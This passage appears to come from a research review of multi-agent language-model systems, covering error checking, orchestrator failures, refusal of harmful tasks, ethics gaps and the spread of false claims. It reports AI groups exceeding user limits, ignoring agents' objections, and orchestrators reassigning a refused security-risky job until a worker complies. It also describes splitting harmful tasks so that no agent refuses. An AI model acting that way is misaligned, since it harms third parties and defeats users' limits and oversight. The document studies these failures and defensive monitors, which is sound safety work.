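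These figures are the same whether one supervisor counts the votes or nine peers pass them round a ring until each has all of them. The supervisor needs 9 messages and the ring needs 72. A hierarchy does slightly worse if three branch leads each collect three votes and report only their branch's majority. Its error is 3.02 per cent without shared failures and 12.42 per cent with them, because the reports leave out how close each branch's vote was. If the leads report the counts, the hierarchy matches the supervisor, since accuracy in this model depends on how much information reaches the point of decision.

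A checker that shares the workers' mistakes is also less useful. Banu's formula for the probability that a worker errs and the checker misses it is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where p is the worker's error probability, q is the checker's probability of missing an error, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With p and q both at 0.1, the result is 0.01 if they are independent, 0.055 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.1 if ρ is 1, which is no better than having no checker. Copies of one language model are likely to have correlated errors, though how strongly is an empirical question.

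In Krishnamaneni's calculation, a verifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time in ordinary cases, and always wrong during a shared failure, gives an error rate of 11.80 per cent if it decides every case, slightly worse than the unchecked majority. An orchestrator with limited time may do better to check unanimous votes before close ones. If a shared failure makes each worker wrong 90 per cent of the time, 24 per cent of unanimous votes are wrong. With a reliable verifier that can check about a quarter of cases, the error rate is 9.98 per cent if it checks the close votes, 9.41 per cent if it checks at random, and 6.73 per cent if it starts with the unanimous votes.

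One remedy is to check the agents' work using a different method from theirs. *Maat* (2026) proposes testing each piece of work against fixed rules, without a language model, when one agent hands it to another. A program that compares every revenue figure with the company's filed accounts won't repeat a worker's misreading. However, it can catch only the kinds of error that someone has written a rule for.

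### What the 17.2 figure measures

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed experimental comparison in December 2025, and later extended it from 180 configurations on four benchmarks to 260 on six. Each configuration combines a language model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small models such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The groups had three workers, plus an orchestrator in the centralised and hybrid versions. Tools and task prompts were the same throughout.

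The study was also meant to match computing budgets by equalising the maximum number of steps, but its listed limits allow a single agent 10 steps and the three workers of a centralised group 45 in total. Single agents actually averaged 7.2 turns per task, and centralised groups averaged 27.7. Some of a group's advantage over a single agent may therefore come from extra computing.

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors they found into four types. The table gives the rate of each type in per cent, where they report it.

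| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

Independent groups made about as many errors as single agents, as expected when nobody compares the outputs. Orchestrators and peers both reduced the first three types of error, and orchestrators did better than peers by at most three percentage points. Hybrid groups had far more misunderstandings than either. These results are fairly direct evidence that checking outputs helps, but weaker evidence that a central coordinator should do the checking.

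The study is better known for its figures on error amplification, which was 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for distributed, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent at 1. These figures estimate how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, based on an analysis of the tokens, or pieces of text, in the agents' logs. They do not mean that independent groups make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

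Error amplification ordinarily means the share of tasks a group fails divided by the share a single agent fails. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent groups, 1.01 for centralised groups and 0.98 for distributed groups. A task-level ratio of 17.2 would be impossible, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, so a group that failed every task would have a ratio of 1.87.

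The two measures can give opposite results. Groups with some form of checking had 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, although their trace-level amplification was well above 1. The trace-level figure for independent groups is also hard to interpret, because their agents never communicate and had no misunderstandings in the error count, yet these groups score highest on a measure of coordination failure.

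Trace-level amplification also does little to explain which groups perform well. The study used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to performance while holding the others constant. Error amplification had no significant relationship with performance by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. The combination of amplification with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), so amplification may matter more on some tasks than on others. But that result is no longer significant after correcting for the 19 terms tested.

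### Results by task

Each arrangement's performance depended heavily on the task. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower each kind of group scored relative to it. The figures for software repair and command-line work are averages of the published results for each model.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
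| Web browsing | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Software repair | 0.52 | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line work | 0.34 | +2% | −19% | −6% |

Centralised groups did best in financial analysis, where workers can study filings, news and market data in parallel. But independent groups also gained 57 per cent there without any check on their work, so most of the benefit probably came from dividing the task rather than from an orchestrator catching errors.

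Distributed groups did better than centralised ones in web browsing, office tasks, planning and command-line work. The comparisons for command-line work and software repair are weak because each model attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement. The web browsing result also varies by model. In a follow-up with three newer models, centralised and distributed groups tied at 0.48 with GPT-5.2, distributed groups won by 0.50 to 0.44 with Gemini 3 Pro, and centralised groups won by 0.48 to 0.40 with Gemini 3 Flash.

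A coordinator can create unnecessary work when it divides up a task. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. In a centralised group, the coordinator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were redundant because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

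Each handover also uses extra tokens. In Banu's illustration, one agent fixes a software bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents take one step each, the two handovers each add 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the recipient to work out what the message left out. The total rises from 300 tokens to 390, and the recipient may still get something wrong. Splitting the job is worthwhile only if it brings in new information or skills, or saves enough time.

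Kim and colleagues found that groups stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of tasks, and they regard this as their most robust finding. One possible reason, under the error-catching model, is that better workers leave fewer errors to catch while the coordinator still adds its own. The 45 per cent rule fitted 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they used to test it. But the regression term that tests whether extra agents help less when a single agent does well is less convincing, because its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

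All these scores measure task performance, so an 80.8 per cent gain in financial analysis is not evidence that centralised groups are easier to control.

### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, ran four centralised systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and had people classify the failures by hand. Orchestrators caused 67.7 per cent of failures, by planning badly or choosing the wrong worker, and workers caused the other 32.3 per cent, by misusing their tools. The orchestrator's share was highest in document retrieval, at 79 per cent, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. In other systems, orchestrators lost track of what the group had already done, and either repeated steps or stopped too early.

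These shares probably overstate how often the orchestrator was the original cause. The orchestrator can often work around a worker's error, but then it has more to read and more decisions to make. If it loses track of the task as a result, the failure counts as the orchestrator's, even though a worker's mistake led to the failure. Zhu and colleagues give this as part of the explanation.

They also tested a range of models as orchestrators of seven workers, on 679 tasks with simulated tool results. One score measured how well the orchestrator detected and recovered from workers' errors, and another measured how often the group completed the whole task.

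| Orchestrator | Handling workers' errors (out of 100) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.4 | 7.4% |

GPT-5 was slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at handling workers' errors, but the groups it orchestrated completed only about a quarter as many tasks. An orchestrator can catch errors well and still fail at planning, so a high detection rate is weak evidence of how often its own mistakes spoil the result.

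When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69 per cent fewer tokens and its success rate on individual steps rose from 25.1 to 30.2 per cent. They suggest that an orchestrator's own long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. They tested this on only two model families, and newer models may cope better with long texts.

Improving the orchestrator would not necessarily remove two-thirds of failures. Kim and colleagues paired stronger and weaker models from the same company in centralised groups and tested them on web browsing. With OpenAI's models, a strong orchestrator with weak workers scored 0.19, and a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.21. The corresponding scores were 0.37 and 0.42 for Anthropic's models, and 0.18 and 0.23 for Google's. The differences are small, but in all three families the group did better when the workers used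 the stronger model.

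## Which arrangement refuses harmful work

A group that makes no mistakes can still do harm if someone gives it a harmful task and no agent refuses. Developers train most language models to refuse such tasks, but a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. How a group divides a task determines how much of it each agent sees, and so which agents can recognise the harm and refuse. Refusal is a matter of safety rather than controllability, because a group that refuses harmful work may be no easier to correct or stop.

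### How dividing a task hides its purpose

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested two centralised systems on the same task, creating a web forum devoted to hating a famous actor. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, the orchestrator hands out one action at a time, so the browser worker received only instructions such as "click on the button" and carried them out. In LangGraph, a framework for building groups of agents, the orchestrator gave the worker the whole task, and the worker refused.

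The orchestrator sees the whole request in both systems, but in Magentic-One it is the only agent that does. Suppose an agent that sees the whole task refuses with probability 0.6, an agent that sees only a fragment never refuses, and any refusal stops the group. With one orchestrator and four workers that see only fragments, the harmful task goes ahead with probability 0.4. If the workers also see the whole task and all five agents decide independently, the probability falls to 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. But copies of one model tend to refuse the same tasks, and if they always agreed, the probability would stay at 0.4 even when the workers saw the whole task.

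Peers that all read the original request know as much about it as informed workers do. In a chain, each peer sees only what the previous one passes on, so it may know as little as a worker told to click a button.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of lost context directly. In their tasks, the user's instruction is harmless and the danger lies in what the agent finds on the computer, such as a phishing email with a malicious script attached. They picked 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but had carried out as a worker under a GPT-5 orchestrator. They then ran Sonnet alone again, with either the user's instruction or the orchestrator's full list of subtasks. It did harm in 27.9 per cent of tasks with the original instruction and in 79.1 per cent with the subtasks. When Sonnet first tried to reconstruct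 the user's intention from the subtasks and then worked from that reconstruction, it did harm in 86.1 per cent.

The model and the tasks were the same each time, so the difference comes from the wording of the instructions. That difference overstates the typical effect, because the researchers chose tasks on which the group had already failed. In the full set of 300 tasks, Sonnet alone did harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0 per cent of tasks, and the group with the GPT-5 orchestrator did so on 92.7 per cent. With Sonnet in both roles, the figure comes to 90.7 per cent, so the GPT-5 orchestrator was not the main cause of the increase.

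### Microsoft's comparison of centralised and distributed groups

The forum task comes from a larger comparison. Arora and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested a single agent, three centralised systems and two distributed ones, all with GPT-4o as the language model. They used four sets of harmful tasks:

- RedCode asks agents to run harmful code.
- SafeArena sets harmful tasks on copies of real websites, such as a discussion forum and a shop.
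- AgentHarm makes openly malicious requests that require several tools.
- Agent Security Bench adds a malicious instruction to an otherwise harmless request.

A second language model, GPT-4.1, read the record of each run and assigned it one of four levels. At level 1 the system refuses immediately. At level 2 it starts the task and then refuses. At level 3 it takes harmful actions but fails to complete the task, and at level 4 it completes the task. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached level 4, so a lower percentage means a safer system.

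| System | RedCode | Agent Security Bench | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46 | 57.3 |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 83.70 | 92.52 | 33.6 | 29 |
| LangGraph, centralised | 52.78 | 75.63 | 16.8 | 19 |
| OpenAI Agents, centralised | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | 20.5 |
| Swarm, distributed | 73 | 99.0 | 15.85 | 65.9 |
| LangGraph, distributed | 24.5 | 83.98 | 17.6 | 27.56 |

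Neither centralised nor distributed systems are consistently safer. The centralised systems did better on AgentHarm, at 19 to 29 per cent against 27.56 and 65.9 per cent for the distributed ones. On SafeArena, three of the four groups scored within two points of each other, the exception being Magentic-One. On RedCode, the centralised systems range from 52.78 to 83.70 per cent and the distributed ones from 24.5 to 73 per cent. How a developer builds a system therefore matters more than whether it is centralised or distributed. Groups were also not always worse than a single agent, which completed more of the SafeArena tasks than any group did.

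LangGraph offers the fairest comparison because it appears in both centralised and distributed forms. The centralised version was about eight points safer on AgentHarm and on Agent Security Bench, the two versions scored almost the same on SafeArena, and the distributed version was 28 points safer on RedCode.

Completion rates can make an incompetent group look safe. On RedCode, distributed LangGraph took harmful actions without finishing the task in another 40.7 per cent of runs. Counting levels 3 and 4 together, distributed LangGraph did something harmful in 65 per cent of runs and centralised LangGraph did so in 88 per cent, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 22. On SafeArena, centralised LangGraph refused immediately in 53.2 per cent of runs, while the distributed version refused immediately in only 3.6 per cent and after starting in 44.4 per cent. A late refusal is less useful if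 the group has already sent a message or deleted a file.

The four outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113.4 per cent, so at least one figure is wrong. If the other three are right, the share of completed tasks should be 7.1 per cent instead of 20.5, which would make centralised systems look better on that benchmark. According to the text, distributed LangGraph also completed fewer SafeArena tasks than the centralised systems, but in the table its figure is slightly higher than centralised LangGraph's. Developers have greatly improved their models' abilities and refusal training since GPT-4o.

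### Refusals that the group ignores

Arora and colleagues sorted the runs of the centralised systems a second time, because the four outcomes don't show which agent refused or whether the others took any notice. The agent that makes the plan may refuse and stop the group, or the group may carry on after that agent refuses or produces no plan. If there is a plan, a worker may refuse and either stop the group or be ignored. In the remaining runs, no agent refuses or a technical error ends the run. The table shows the main results for AgentHarm, in per cent.

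| What happened | Magentic-One | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner refused and the group stopped | 3.49 | 78.74 | 87.40 |
| A worker refused and the group stopped | 51.97 | 4.72 | 2.36 |
| A worker refused and the group carried on | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| No agent refused | 26.77 | 15.75 | 7.87 |

All three systems used the same model, but in Magentic-One it was usually a worker that stopped the task. Magentic-One puts the planner's answer into a template under a heading for the plan, so when the planner refused, its apology appeared there instead of a plan. No rule required the orchestrator to stop at that point. It went on to call the workers, and the group depended on one of them to refuse.

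Which agent refuses also depends on the model. With Qwen3 30B, a smaller model, planners in Magentic-One never stopped an AgentHarm task, but workers stopped 81.89 per cent of the tasks. In 99.26 per cent of Magentic-One's runs on RedCode, which requires a judgement about code, no agent refused.

Orchestrators seldom overrode their workers' refusals. The highest reliable figure is 4.69 per cent, for Magentic-One on RedCode. Groups ignored their planner's refusal far more often in one case, OpenAI Agents on Agent Security Bench, where this happened in 43.59 per cent of runs.

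An orchestrator typically overrides a worker's refusal by giving the job to another worker, which looks like ordinary management. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a worker refused to add an unknown entry to the file a computer uses to find websites, and explained the security risk. The orchestrator gave the job to a second worker, which judged the entry safe and added it. An orchestrator should reassign work when a worker fails because of a broken tool or an honest error. But if it treats a refusal as another kind of failure, it will keep reassigning the work until a worker complies.

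### Newer tests

The Microsoft study compares finished systems that differ in many ways at once. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of topology by keeping the same four specialists and changing only how they communicate. In the star, an orchestrator directs them. In the chain, they work in a fixed order without an orchestrator, and in the mesh they pass work to each other freely. For browser tasks, one specialist opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks each arrangement completed.

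| Tasks and model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Browser, Qwen3-VL | 9.0 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Browser, GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code, GPT-4o | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Code, GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Desktop, GPT-4o | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Desktop, GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

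On browser tasks with GPT-4o, the star was more than four times as likely as the mesh to complete a harmful task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each peer in the mesh sees the goal and can refuse it, while the specialists in the star see only single instructions. The mesh was also worse at harmless tasks, but when its peers could read each other's full history, they completed 97.6 per cent of harmless tasks, as many as the star, and still only 8 per cent of harmful ones. Lower capability alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks.

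A star with a single worker that had all the tools completed 5 per cent of harmful browser tasks, half the single agent's rate, so having an orchestrator did not in itself make the group less safe. The figure rose to 38 per cent when two specialists split the tools between them. A centralised group can therefore be safer than a single agent or much less safe, depending on how finely it divides the work.

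The chain was the riskiest arrangement for code. Its agents design, write, review and test a program in turn, and a harmful request may look like a normal specification by the time it reaches the second agent. The desktop results are weaker evidence, because there were only 44 harmful tasks and the GPT-4o groups completed none of the harmless ones.

GPT-5.4 almost never completed harmful browser or coding tasks in any arrangement, so good refusal training can make up for dividing a task in a way that hides its purpose. This result applies to openly harmful requests. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler problem, using 600 harmless office tasks and models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each task the user reserved certain actions, for example by asking for a batch of payments to be prepared but not sent. Hierarchies took a reserved action in 11.7 per cent of tasks, peers in 0.7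 per cent and single agents in 0.4 per cent. Hierarchies also completed more of the required work, 97.1 per cent against 86.1 per cent for peers.

The user's limit usually disappeared at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. Adding layers made violations more likely. They occurred in 2.7 per cent of tasks in hierarchies with one level of supervisors and 19.8 per cent in those with three. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or lost the limit in 44.7 per cent of tasks, but those with a hierarchy took a reserved action in only 1.0 per cent, because the workers still held back. Having Sol lead cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers saves money, but these mixed hierarchies took a reserved action in 24.9 per cent of tasks, more than hierarchies made up entirely of Sol or entirely of Nano (9.4 per cent).

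These violations are closer to a failure of controllability, since an instruction from the user did not persist, and are not failures to refuse a harmful request. However, the user gave that instruction at the start, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could correct a group already at work.

### Groups that behave worse than their members

An agent can avoid harm by refusing a dubious task, or by accepting it and carrying it out responsibly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten were for a consultancy whose agents exchange emails and write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on American enforcement cases over matters such as discriminatory lending and cheating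 on emissions tests. The other two were for a software team, which built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from customers who often refinance their loans or pay late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. A single agent refused and proposed fairer products. A group of agents recommended targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and producing documentation to defend the practice to regulators.

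A language model scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. This was partly because single agents refused more often and each refusal received a perfect score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups found a smaller but still large gap of 0.87 standard deviations. The groups did better on business goals, so general incompetence doesn't explain their lower ethics scores.

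Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. The first was that the task was divided among agents. Those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. The second was that objections had no effect. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then left them out of later emails, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those who had gone along. In the software team, one agent devised a test strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another for approval. The other agent, which had built a more balanced system itself, approved the strategy without comment.

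The researchers also varied the structure by sampling 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, organised as hierarchies, around a hub, as flat groups or with random links. Structure made little difference, although hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. This is weak evidence about distributed control, because the structures differed mainly in who could email whom. Every consultancy, including the flat ones, had one communication director who wrote the final proposal.

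The gap also depends on the model. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 0.483 with Opus 4.1 and 0.045 with Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sepsis task, it fell from 0.154 to 0.007. For the news recommender, it stayed at 0.142 because single agents and groups improved equally. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because single agents scored badly too.

### Remedies and their costs

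The most obvious remedy is to tell every worker what the work is for. The best evidence for this is Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which the same model did far less harm when given the user's own instruction than when given a list of subtasks. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) similarly found that when single agents had lost track of a harmful request after many tool calls, repeating the request just before the final answer made them more likely to refuse.

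Giving agents more information does not always reduce harm, however. When Hagag and colleagues let every agent in a star read the group's full history, the share of harmful browser tasks completed rose from 31 to 33 per cent with GPT-4o and from 35 to 45 per cent with Llama 70B. A long record of clicks and page loads may convey the purpose of a task less clearly than a plain statement would.

Delegating larger pieces of work also leads to more refusals, mainly by the orchestrator. On 80 tasks, Ding and colleagues varied how many steps a worker could take on each subtask. With 2 steps, the orchestrator refused 5 tasks and the worker refused 1. With 20 steps, enough for the whole task, the orchestrator refused 15 and the worker refused 2. To delegate the whole task at once, the orchestrator had to write out the full plan, which made the danger easier to recognise. Even so, neither agent refused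 most of the tasks.

No arrangement of agents helps if the user divides the task before the group sees it, because no agent is told the task's purpose and so none can pass it on. The hackers in the espionage campaign divided their task this way with Claude. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests for this by giving an agent harmless-looking parts of a harmful task one at a time and clearing its history between parts.

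A second remedy is to make refusals binding, so that an orchestrator can't take a refused task to another worker. In the Microsoft results on Agent Security Bench, this would have stopped the 43.59 per cent of OpenAI Agents runs in which the group ignored its planner. On RedCode, it would have stopped only about 8 per cent of Magentic-One's runs, because no agent refused in 79 per cent of them.

Binding refusals also block more legitimate work. If each of five agents wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless tasks, independently of the others, and any one of them can stop the group, the group will turn down 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent of harmless tasks. The share can be much higher. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, a safety system that watches an agent's screen and reasoning and steers the agent towards refusal when it detects danger. With one small model, MirrorGuard cut the share of tasks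 that ended in harm from 100 to 24 per cent, but it also refused 17 of 36 harmless tasks. One compromise is to let a refusal pause the work until a person decides, though this takes up the person's time.

The third remedy is to recheck the plan as the work proceeds. Arora and colleagues blame some of Magentic-One's failures on an orchestrator that followed a finished plan without reconsidering it. Claude models have a similar weakness when they work alone. Ding and colleagues found that when these models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Adding a reviewer is not enough, though. Shen and colleagues report that simple reviews did not close the ethics gap, and their software reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve.

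A check works better when it doesn't rely on what the agents tell each other. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent read only the user's request and the list of tools, then decide which tools the group could use immediately, which needed approval and which were forbidden. A monitor compared every tool call with these rules. This reduced unauthorised actions with every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The tests automatically approved every confirmation request, so a user who read the requests could have prevented more violations.

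The researchers also tried passing the rules down the chain of command, with each agent allowed to tighten them but not loosen them. This prevented every unauthorised action, but agents tightened the rules so much that in the worst case the group could not make 54.5 per cent of the calls it needed. An independent check was therefore better, even though it let a few violations through.

Checking agents' actions against the user's request can't stop a user who asks for something harmful, because the user has authorised the harmful action. The check needs rules from someone other than the user. *QuadSentinel* (2025) compares several guards that use such rules, including one that turns written safety rules into a program and blocks any action that breaks them. That guard reads only one agent's records, so a group could still get a harmful task past it by dividing the task finely enough.

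## How corruption spreads from one agent to the rest

A group can also go wrong without a harmful request if one agent picks up a false belief and passes it on. Suppose the battery maker now uses ten agents, and one of them reads a false claim on a trade blog that a competitor has lost its largest customer. In a star, a worker can tell only the orchestrator at the hub, but the orchestrator can tell all nine workers. In a chain, each agent can tell only its neighbours. In a fully connected group, all nine peers may hear the claim at once, but it has to compete with more messages from other agents, because each peer also hears from eight others who never saw the blog.

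### The infection threshold

Disease models account for the number of routes along which a false claim can spread. Liu and Van Mieghem (2018) describe a standard one in *Network localization is unalterable by infections in bursts*. An infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which it can be infected again. Here, an agent is infected while it repeats the false claim and recovers when it drops the claim.

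In a fully connected group of ten, each agent has nine neighbours. If x is the probability that an agent is infected, then while x is small,

x' = 9βx − δx,

so the claim spreads only if β/δ is above 1/9. In a star, let h be the hub's probability of infection and w each worker's:

h' = 9βw − δh

w' = βh − δw

Infection grows fastest when the hub is three times as likely to be infected as a worker (h = 3w). Both probabilities then grow at the rate 3β − δ, so the claim spreads only if β/δ is above 1/3.

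The numbers 9 and 3 are the largest eigenvalues, λ, of the two networks' adjacency matrices, which contain a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that an infection dies out exponentially if β/δ is below 1/λ and persists if it is above. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié show in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that λ is √(n − 1) for a star of n agents and n − 1 for a fully connected group. With ten agents, the threshold is 0.33 for the star and 0.11 for the fully connected group. A chain of ten has a λ of 1.92 and a threshold of 0.52. If β/δ is 0.2, the claim dies out in the chain and the star but persists in the fully connected group.

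The rule is more reliable below the threshold than above it. It comes from an averaged model that treats neighbours' infections as independent. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), 1/λ is only a lower bound on the threshold in the exact model, so a claim slightly above 1/λ may still die out.

### Why the threshold hides the hub's role

Since λ is a single number for the whole network, it doesn't show how much the spread depends on where the infection starts. Draief and colleagues use a simpler model to work this out. Each infected agent tries once to infect each neighbour, succeeds with probability β, and then recovers permanently.

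When β is 0.2, an infected hub convinces an average of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 workers. Those workers have nobody else to tell, so an average of 2.8 agents, including the hub, come to believe the claim. If a worker is infected first, it convinces the hub with probability 0.2. If it succeeds, the hub convinces an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 other workers. The expected total is therefore 1 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 1.52 agents. The table also includes the same calculation for a chain and a fully connected group.

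| Ten agents | λ | Threshold, 1/λ | Agents that ever believe the claim, with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, starting at one end | 1.92 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Star, starting with a worker | 3 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| Star, starting with the hub | 3 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Fully connected | 9 | 0.11 | 6.8 |

The hub has a greater effect on the spread in larger groups. In a star of 101 agents with β = 0.05, an infected hub leads to an average of 6 believers, compared with 1.3 for an infected worker, though both cases are well below the threshold.

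Protection also works better when there is a hub to protect. If the orchestrator checks every claim and never believes a false one, false claims have no route between workers and λ falls from 3 to 0. Making one peer in the fully connected group equally careful only reduces λ from 9 to 8, and it would take six such peers to reduce it to 3. Many networks are neither pure stars nor fully connected. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2018), in *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading*, found that in most real networks, spread near the threshold centres either on the largest hub and its neighbours or on a densely connected core. The success of simple immunisation strategies depends heavily on which of the two it is, so protecting the most connected agent may achieve little if a cluster of peers elsewhere keeps passing the claim around.

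### A false claim among language models

In the infection model, the fully connected group is the most vulnerable, more so than even a star whose hub is infected. This ranking depends on the assumption that an extra link adds exposure without weakening the other links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) adapts the model to a single false claim spreading among language-model agents and examines that assumption.

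Each agent is in one of four states. It has not met the claim, has received it without repeating it, asserts it as true, or has rejected it and still has the correction available. An observer can assign these states from the agents' messages, without having to know what a model "believes". When all agents are alike, the claim spreads at first if

qτλ > 1,

where τ is the exposure that an asserting agent gives each neighbour before someone corrects it, and q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim. With τ at 0.6 and q at 1/3, the product qτ is 0.2, so for ten agents the left side is 0.6 in a star and 1.8 in a fully connected group.

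The result changes if each sender has a fixed total exposure, b, and divides it among its recipients. The condition becomes qb > 1 for every topology, because each extra link weakens the others. A post on a shared message board reaches nine readers as easily as one, so it fits the earlier assumption. An agent that can send only a limited number of individual messages is closer to the fixed-total case. Even with a fixed total, topology can affect how far a claim eventually spreads. In simulations of 32 agents with qb fixed at 1.2, the share of runs in which at least seven agents adopted the claim ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent, depending on the number of links.

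Links also help agents compare answers. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, each right 65 per cent of the time. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours', and needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. If τ is 0.12 and exposed agents adopt a false claim a third of the time, the claim stays below the threshold with up to 24 neighbours each, so 16 to 24 neighbours meets both requirements. If they adopt it two-thirds of the time, no number of neighbours meets both. The example optimistically assumes that the agents' errors are independent.

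The researchers also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 in a ring, in a denser network where each copy had four neighbours, and in a fully connected group. One agent started with a false answer to a fictional question. On average, 0.67 of its neighbours adopted the answer in the ring, 1.33 in the denser network and 1.67 in the fully connected group. In all three networks, this was a third of the neighbours exposed to it.

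This result follows almost entirely from the experiment's design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher number. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80, so a third of the neighbours were bound to accept the false report. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how readily language models believe false claims when no reliability is stated, and it didn't include a star network.

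### One stubborn agent

The infection model leaves out the competition between messages. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, include it by applying a model that Friedkin and Johnsen developed for human opinions. Each agent i has a belief b_i(t), such as the probability it gives the false claim in round t, and updates it as follows:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

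The first term pulls the agent towards its initial belief, s_i, which comes from its training and instructions. The agent's stubbornness, γ_i, sets the strength of this pull. The second term is the agent's tendency to keep its current belief, which depends on its resistance to influence, α_i. The third is the influence of its neighbours. The weight w_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

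With γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5, the three terms have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent that started at 0.1, is now at 0.3 and has neighbours averaging 0.8 moves to 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.46. Once beliefs stop changing, b_i(t+1) equals b_i(t), and rearranging the equation gives

b = (1/3) × initial belief + (2/3) × neighbours' average.

The second fraction, ψ, measures the agent's overall susceptibility to its neighbours.

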